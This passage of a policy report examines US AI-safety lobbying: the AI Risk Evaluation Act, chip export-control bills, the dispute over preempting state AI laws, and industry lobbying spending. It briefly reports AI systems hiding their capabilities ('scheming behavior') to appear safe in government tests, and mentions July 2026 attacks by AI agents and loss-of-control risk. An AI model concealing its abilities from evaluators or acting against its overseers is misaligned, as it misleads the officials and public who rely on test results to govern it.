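The bill would also create a security risk. It would let the Energy Department collect the code and weights of the most powerful American models, which Beall wants to keep from China, but it has no rules for protecting them. The department is a sensible choice because it guards nuclear weapons secrets, but spies would still have one more place to steal the models from.

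Clark worried instead that the tests were not ready. He told Ro Khanna that the existing voluntary agreements covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyberattack. He wanted agreed standards first, ideally within a year, and then a decision on whether to make testing compulsory. This would be a serious objection to a bill that required products to pass a test, because a bad test could block a safe product. It matters less for a bill meant to collect data and improve the tests. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours the bill largely for that reason, as a foundation that would help the government keep up with AI.

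Weak tests could still do harm by reassuring people. The bill lists "scheming behavior", which includes an AI hiding what it can do, among the things to look for. A system that hid its abilities well would look safe in the results Congress would use to make decisions.

The July 2026 attacks, which involved unreleased models, exposed another gap. MacCarthy and Beier report that AI companies are now investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. The Hawley bill's ban on release would not have stopped a company from using its own model internally. The bill's duty to share information starts with the training run, so the department might have known about such a model, but that would not have given officials the power to halt an experiment.

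### The chip bills

Beall complained at the hearing that the United States had imposed chip controls in 2022 but taken a long time to enforce them. Each of AIPN's four main chip bills addresses a different weakness in those controls.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include technology that verifies their location, and companies would have to tell the government when they detected a diversion. Beall called such measures "absolutely instrumental". He recommended the Remote Access Security Act, the bill against cloud rentals, to Ashley Hinson as one of the two most urgent steps Congress could take.

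The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a bigger role in AI chip exports. According to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make certain certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing sales of sensitive AI chips to countries such as China. The bill would also write into law a ban on selling those countries the most capable chips, and speed up sales to allies by trusted American companies. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, compares the arrangement to that for weapons sales.

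The MATCH Act would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines, because those controls are of limited use if a Chinese factory can buy similar equipment from an allied country. A House Select Committee report says that China cannot yet make the best AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants because its manufacturing equipment is weak. Most of the remaining trade bills on AIPN's list concern enforcement, including two about the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. Clark told the committee that the department needed more technical staff to design and monitor the controls.

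Critics doubt that any of this will hold China back for long. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, China's ability to find other routes, and the cost to American companies. The Chip Security and MATCH Acts try to fix the first two problems, which are therefore better arguments for the bills than against them. On cost, Raja Krishnamoorthi showed the hearing a chart of Nvidia's revenue rising after the controls began, but the chart doesn't show how much more the company might have sold without them.

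The point about other routes is harder to answer. Mahnken supports export controls but warned the committee that they would not be enough because China would improve over time. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. AIPN could reply that it only needs to delay China. But a delay reduces the risk of an American company losing control of its own system only if the company uses the extra time to be careful, and none of these four bills would make it do so.

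### Reporting, defence and the size of the request

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. This complements government testing, since staff may know about problems that testers never see. AIPN added the AI Incident Reporting Act to its list in the spring of 2026, shortly before the July attacks showed why such reports might be useful. *Our Priorities*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also calls for whistleblower protection and a legal basis for CAISI.

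Under defence, AIPN lists the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which aims to protect advanced American AI from foreign theft, and the AI Guardrails Act of 2026 (S.4113), which would limit military uses of AI. The similarly named GUARDRAILS Act (S.4216) is a separate bill that belongs to the dispute over state AI laws. AIPN also lists "foreign AGI development monitoring" under defence, but names no bill for it. That could mean using intelligence agencies to watch for a Chinese breakthrough, which would help with both of Beall's races. It would help America compete, and it might also reveal the emergency that he thought should trigger talks with Beijing.

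These requests are modest compared with the danger AIPN describes. Starr wrote that without guardrails humanity was more likely to lose control of its future to AI, but none of the main bills would let the government stop a company from training a system that officials thought uncontrollable. Beall had gone further in the Gladstone report, which proposed licences and a legal limit on computing power.

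AIPN's best defence is that Congress is unlikely to restrict something it does not yet understand. The Hawley bill would produce evidence and then a plan, which could include licensing. That order makes sense if there is time, but Beall said in May 2025 that the country might have only three years. A programme that took effect in 2027 would not have to deliver its first recommendations until 2028.

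### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The chip bills had gone much further than the testing bill. The table gives the last steps on record for the four most prominent.

| Bill | Committee progress | Latest prospects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | With the Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025 | New cosponsor in March 2026, but no committee vote on record |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 21 January 2026 | Due to join the Senate defence bill in July |
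| Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 | Due to join the Senate defence bill in July |
| MATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36–8 on 22 April 2026 | Stronger version due to join the Senate defence bill in July |

The vote counts come from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. An article on the *Tech* (2026) page of Senator Banks' office reported in July that all three chip bills would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by a bill's leaders. It warned that much about the Senate defence bill was still unsettled. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so this was a promising but uncertain route. Lawmakers had tried and failed to attach another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls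 Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

The Hawley bill had no such vehicle. In mid-2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* page still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to committee as its latest action. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee, had become a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but predicted that industry opposition would be an obstacle. A broader draft bill from Blackburn's office has a section with nearly the same headings, including one on the duty to participate, so the idea could survive even if the Hawley bill does not. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

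The White House had obtained a voluntary version of some of what the network asks for. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

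These commitments could bring results sooner than any bill, and safety teams inside the companies might notice dangerous experiments that a rule about releases would miss. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, whereas under the Hawley bill the government would run the tests and could fine a company that refused to take part. The timing is also awkward, because the companies must have auditors in place a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. The VET AI Act's audit guidelines might have helped with this. AIPN does not appear to have responded publicly to the accord.

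## Where did it stand on state AI laws, and how does it compare with other AI lobbies?

Most of the bills AIPN lobbies on would give the federal government new duties, but the biggest fight in Congress over AI in 2025 was about whether states could keep regulating AI at all. AIPN took little visible part in it. The group does not appear to have published a statement on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so the best evidence of its position is one answer Beall gave at the June hearing.

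### The moratorium and Beall's answer

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill with a provision on AI. The provision would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress usually preempts state rules to replace them with its own, but here it had almost no rules to put in their place.

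ARI opposed the idea early. Haykel's paper for the group, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), examined state laws in five areas, ranging from consumer protection to children's safety online, to judge which ones the moratorium would void. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. He feared that the states would be unable to act and the country would have no national policy either.

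On 25 June, six days before the Senate voted, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked Beall how the lack of a moratorium or preemption would affect AI. Beall called it "a really tough question". If companies had to deal with 5,000 pieces of state legislation, he said, America would certainly slow down in its race with China. But he also said polls showed that the public was worried and wanted federal guardrails. Ideally, he said, there would be both federal guardrails and federal preemption.

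This avoided the question before the Senate, which was whether to pass preemption without the guardrails. Beall did not say whether he would give up preemption or the guardrails if he could not have both. His comparison with nuclear power is a good argument against ten years with no rules, but he did not apply it to the moratorium.

Clark went further, telling LaHood that there had to be a federal solution. When Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said he worried that Congress would lose the chance to learn from the states, Clark replied that without a federal framework "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level." Moulton said he hoped his colleagues would remember this when they voted. The contrast with Beall is partly accidental, because Moulton asked only Clark, whose company had already publicly taken a side.

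On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes heavy media scrutiny and opposition from both parties before the vote. There is no public sign that AIPN contributed to the result, and the margin was too wide for any single lobby to claim to have decided it.

AIPN may have had good reasons to stay vague. It needs support from both parties, and Beall's formula offered something to each. It also had less at stake than most advocacy groups, because state AI laws in mid-2025 mostly dealt with current harms. At the same hearing, Krishnamoorthi praised an Illinois bill to ban therapy chatbots. A moratorium would have threatened laws like that one without affecting how hard superintelligence would be to control. State laws became more relevant to AIPN's concerns later in 2025, when California and New York enacted safety laws for the most advanced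 models.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress declined to put a moratorium into that year's defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order instead on 11 December.

The order directs federal agencies to make state AI laws harder to pass and enforce, but LawAI, a legal research group, says it "does not, and could not, preempt" them. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge these laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

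By June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadlines, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Commerce Department had not published its evaluation of onerous state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission was still waiting to consider a national disclosure standard. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

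By then Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the act, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing suggests that federal pressure can weaken a state law without preempting it, though it does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

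Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act (S.4216), which Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced on 26 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* would repeal the executive order and, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026), bar federal spending on carrying it out. The Office of Senator Chris Murphy, a co-author of the effort, says the aim is to stop states from losing federal funds for passing AI safeguards. MeriTalk lists five Democratic sponsors of a House version, including Ted Lieu, who had shared Beall's post about briefing the House Democrats.

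AIPN does not appear to have said publicly whether it supports the bill. Beall's ideal doesn't show which side AIPN would take, because the bill would undo one president's order but leave Congress free to override state laws later.

Congress has since tried to write the kind of bargain Beall described. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good unless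 Congress changed it.

As Bullock's objection shows, Beall's answer is incomplete because he has not said how strong federal rules must be before it is worth giving up state laws to get them. Almost everyone in this debate says they want federal rules, but they disagree on this point.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It grew out of the earlier draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements varying by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce general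 laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

This is close to what Beall told LaHood he wanted, although it lacks the classified tests. In November Trahan proposed a less restrictive approach, "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would bring back some of the problem that worried Beall, since companies might again face different rules in different states.

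No federal law preempting state AI laws had passed by the end of November 2026. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). That makes Trahan's version more likely to be the starting point, though President Trump could still veto it.

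### How AIPN differs from other safety groups

The comparison with ARI partly supports Starr's claim that AIPN stands out for raising AGI and loss of control with lawmakers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads ARI, which is also a 501(c)(4). ARI works on more subjects than AIPN, and much of Haykel's paper is about products people already use. But ARI shares AIPN's interest in CAISI and in protecting whistleblowers, so the two groups often want the same things from Congress.

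Two other groups had more to lose from federal preemption of state AI laws than AIPN, which lobbies in Washington and has no state campaigns of its own. Encode, which began as a youth movement, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit, both sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and preemption would have kept the two groups from pursuing similar state laws.

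The group most similar to AIPN was the Center for AI Policy, which Thomas Larsen had co-founded before he worked at AIPN. It warned Congress openly about catastrophic risks before AIPN did, and it asked for more, including government licensing of the most advanced systems. In 2025 it announced that it was running out of money, and it closed later that year, while AIPN kept operating.

The Alliance for Secure AI may be the surviving group closest to AIPN. The chief executive of its sister organisation is Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican consultant who launched a super PAC with Beall in 2024. In August 2026 the Alliance's senior policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that Congress should not let the dispute over preemption block a federal framework. Like Beall, the Alliance cares more about getting federal rules than about what happens to state ones.

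Starr's claim was reasonable for early 2025, at least as a description of emphasis. It is much weaker now that the heads of AI companies talk about losing control of AI and members of Congress raise the subject too. AIPN's combination of former defence officials, chip controls and mostly Republican lobbyists is still unusual, but the Republican connections will help less from January, when Democrats start choosing which bills get a hearing.

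### What the industry spends

AIPN spends far less on lobbying than the companies it wants Congress to regulate. The table uses second-quarter figures from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta's figure is for the third quarter and comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). AIPN's figure is for the third quarter of 2025, as reported by Legis1.

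| Organisation | Quarter | Federal lobbying | Multiple of AIPN's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPN | Third, 2025 | $124,000 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Second, 2026 | $1.2 million | about 10 |
| Nvidia | Second, 2026 | $1.25 million | about 10 |
| Anthropic | Second, 2026 | $1.97 million | about 16 |
| Meta | Third, 2026 | $5.9 million | about 48 |

The multiples are rough because the figures cover different quarters and AIPN has hired more lobbyists since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

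These companies have different priorities. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That overlaps heavily with AIPN's list. OpenAI focused more on copyright, energy and infrastructure for its data centres. Steinhauser told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was an exaggeration, since the second-largest spender among the AI developers in the table favours some of the rules he wants.

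Election spending is separate from lobbying and much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Dark money groups can spend on elections without naming their donors.

The largest of these operations is Leading the Future, a network that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June, according to *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that cites federal election filings. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major donors. OpenAI says Brockman gave in a personal capacity.

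Anthropic has funded much of the other side, giving $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Anthropic-affiliated groups ran a $10 million effort to support Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future attacked Bores, and he lost.

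AIPN is a lobby, not a campaign fund, but it is linked to this fight through Chris Stewart, the best-known of its hired lobbyists, who founded the Public First network with ARI's Brad Carson. A member of Congress who meets Stewart about an AIPN bill may well know that he also helps lead a group with tens of millions of dollars for elections. This could give AIPN more influence than its own budget would.

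### Whose interests does safety lobbying serve?

Some members of Congress suspect that AI companies use safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, made that argument about Anthropic, telling Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Critics could extend the charge to AIPN, because Stewart's election group takes Anthropic's money and Jaan Tallinn, the source of most of AIPI's itemised income, was an early investor in the company.

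These connections are real, but they don't show that AIPN works for Anthropic. The Hawley bill would require Anthropic to undergo government tests, and the FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the largest developers. Tallinn funded AI safety research long before Anthropic existed, so a shared fear of advanced AI explains the pattern at least as well as a shared financial interest. AIPN could help its case by naming its larger donors, as its sister charity partly does.

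Another complaint is that groups like AIPN distract Congress from harms that people already suffer. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss of control as remote. But the complaint has some merit on preemption, because a group focused mainly on superintelligence might accept a federal safety law that cancels state protections against, say, harmful chatbots. Beall's answer to LaHood did not mention the people who would lose those protections.

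People who fear superintelligence most make the opposite criticism, that AIPN asks for too little. Sanders wants a permanent ban, and the AI Futures Project wants a long delay. In response, AIPN can cite the Center for AI Policy, which called for licensing and ran out of money, but this is limited support for moderation because the Center's donors gave up on it before Congress had voted on its ideas. A better defence is that the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and incident reports, has sponsors from both parties, though even this modest bill has not yet become law.
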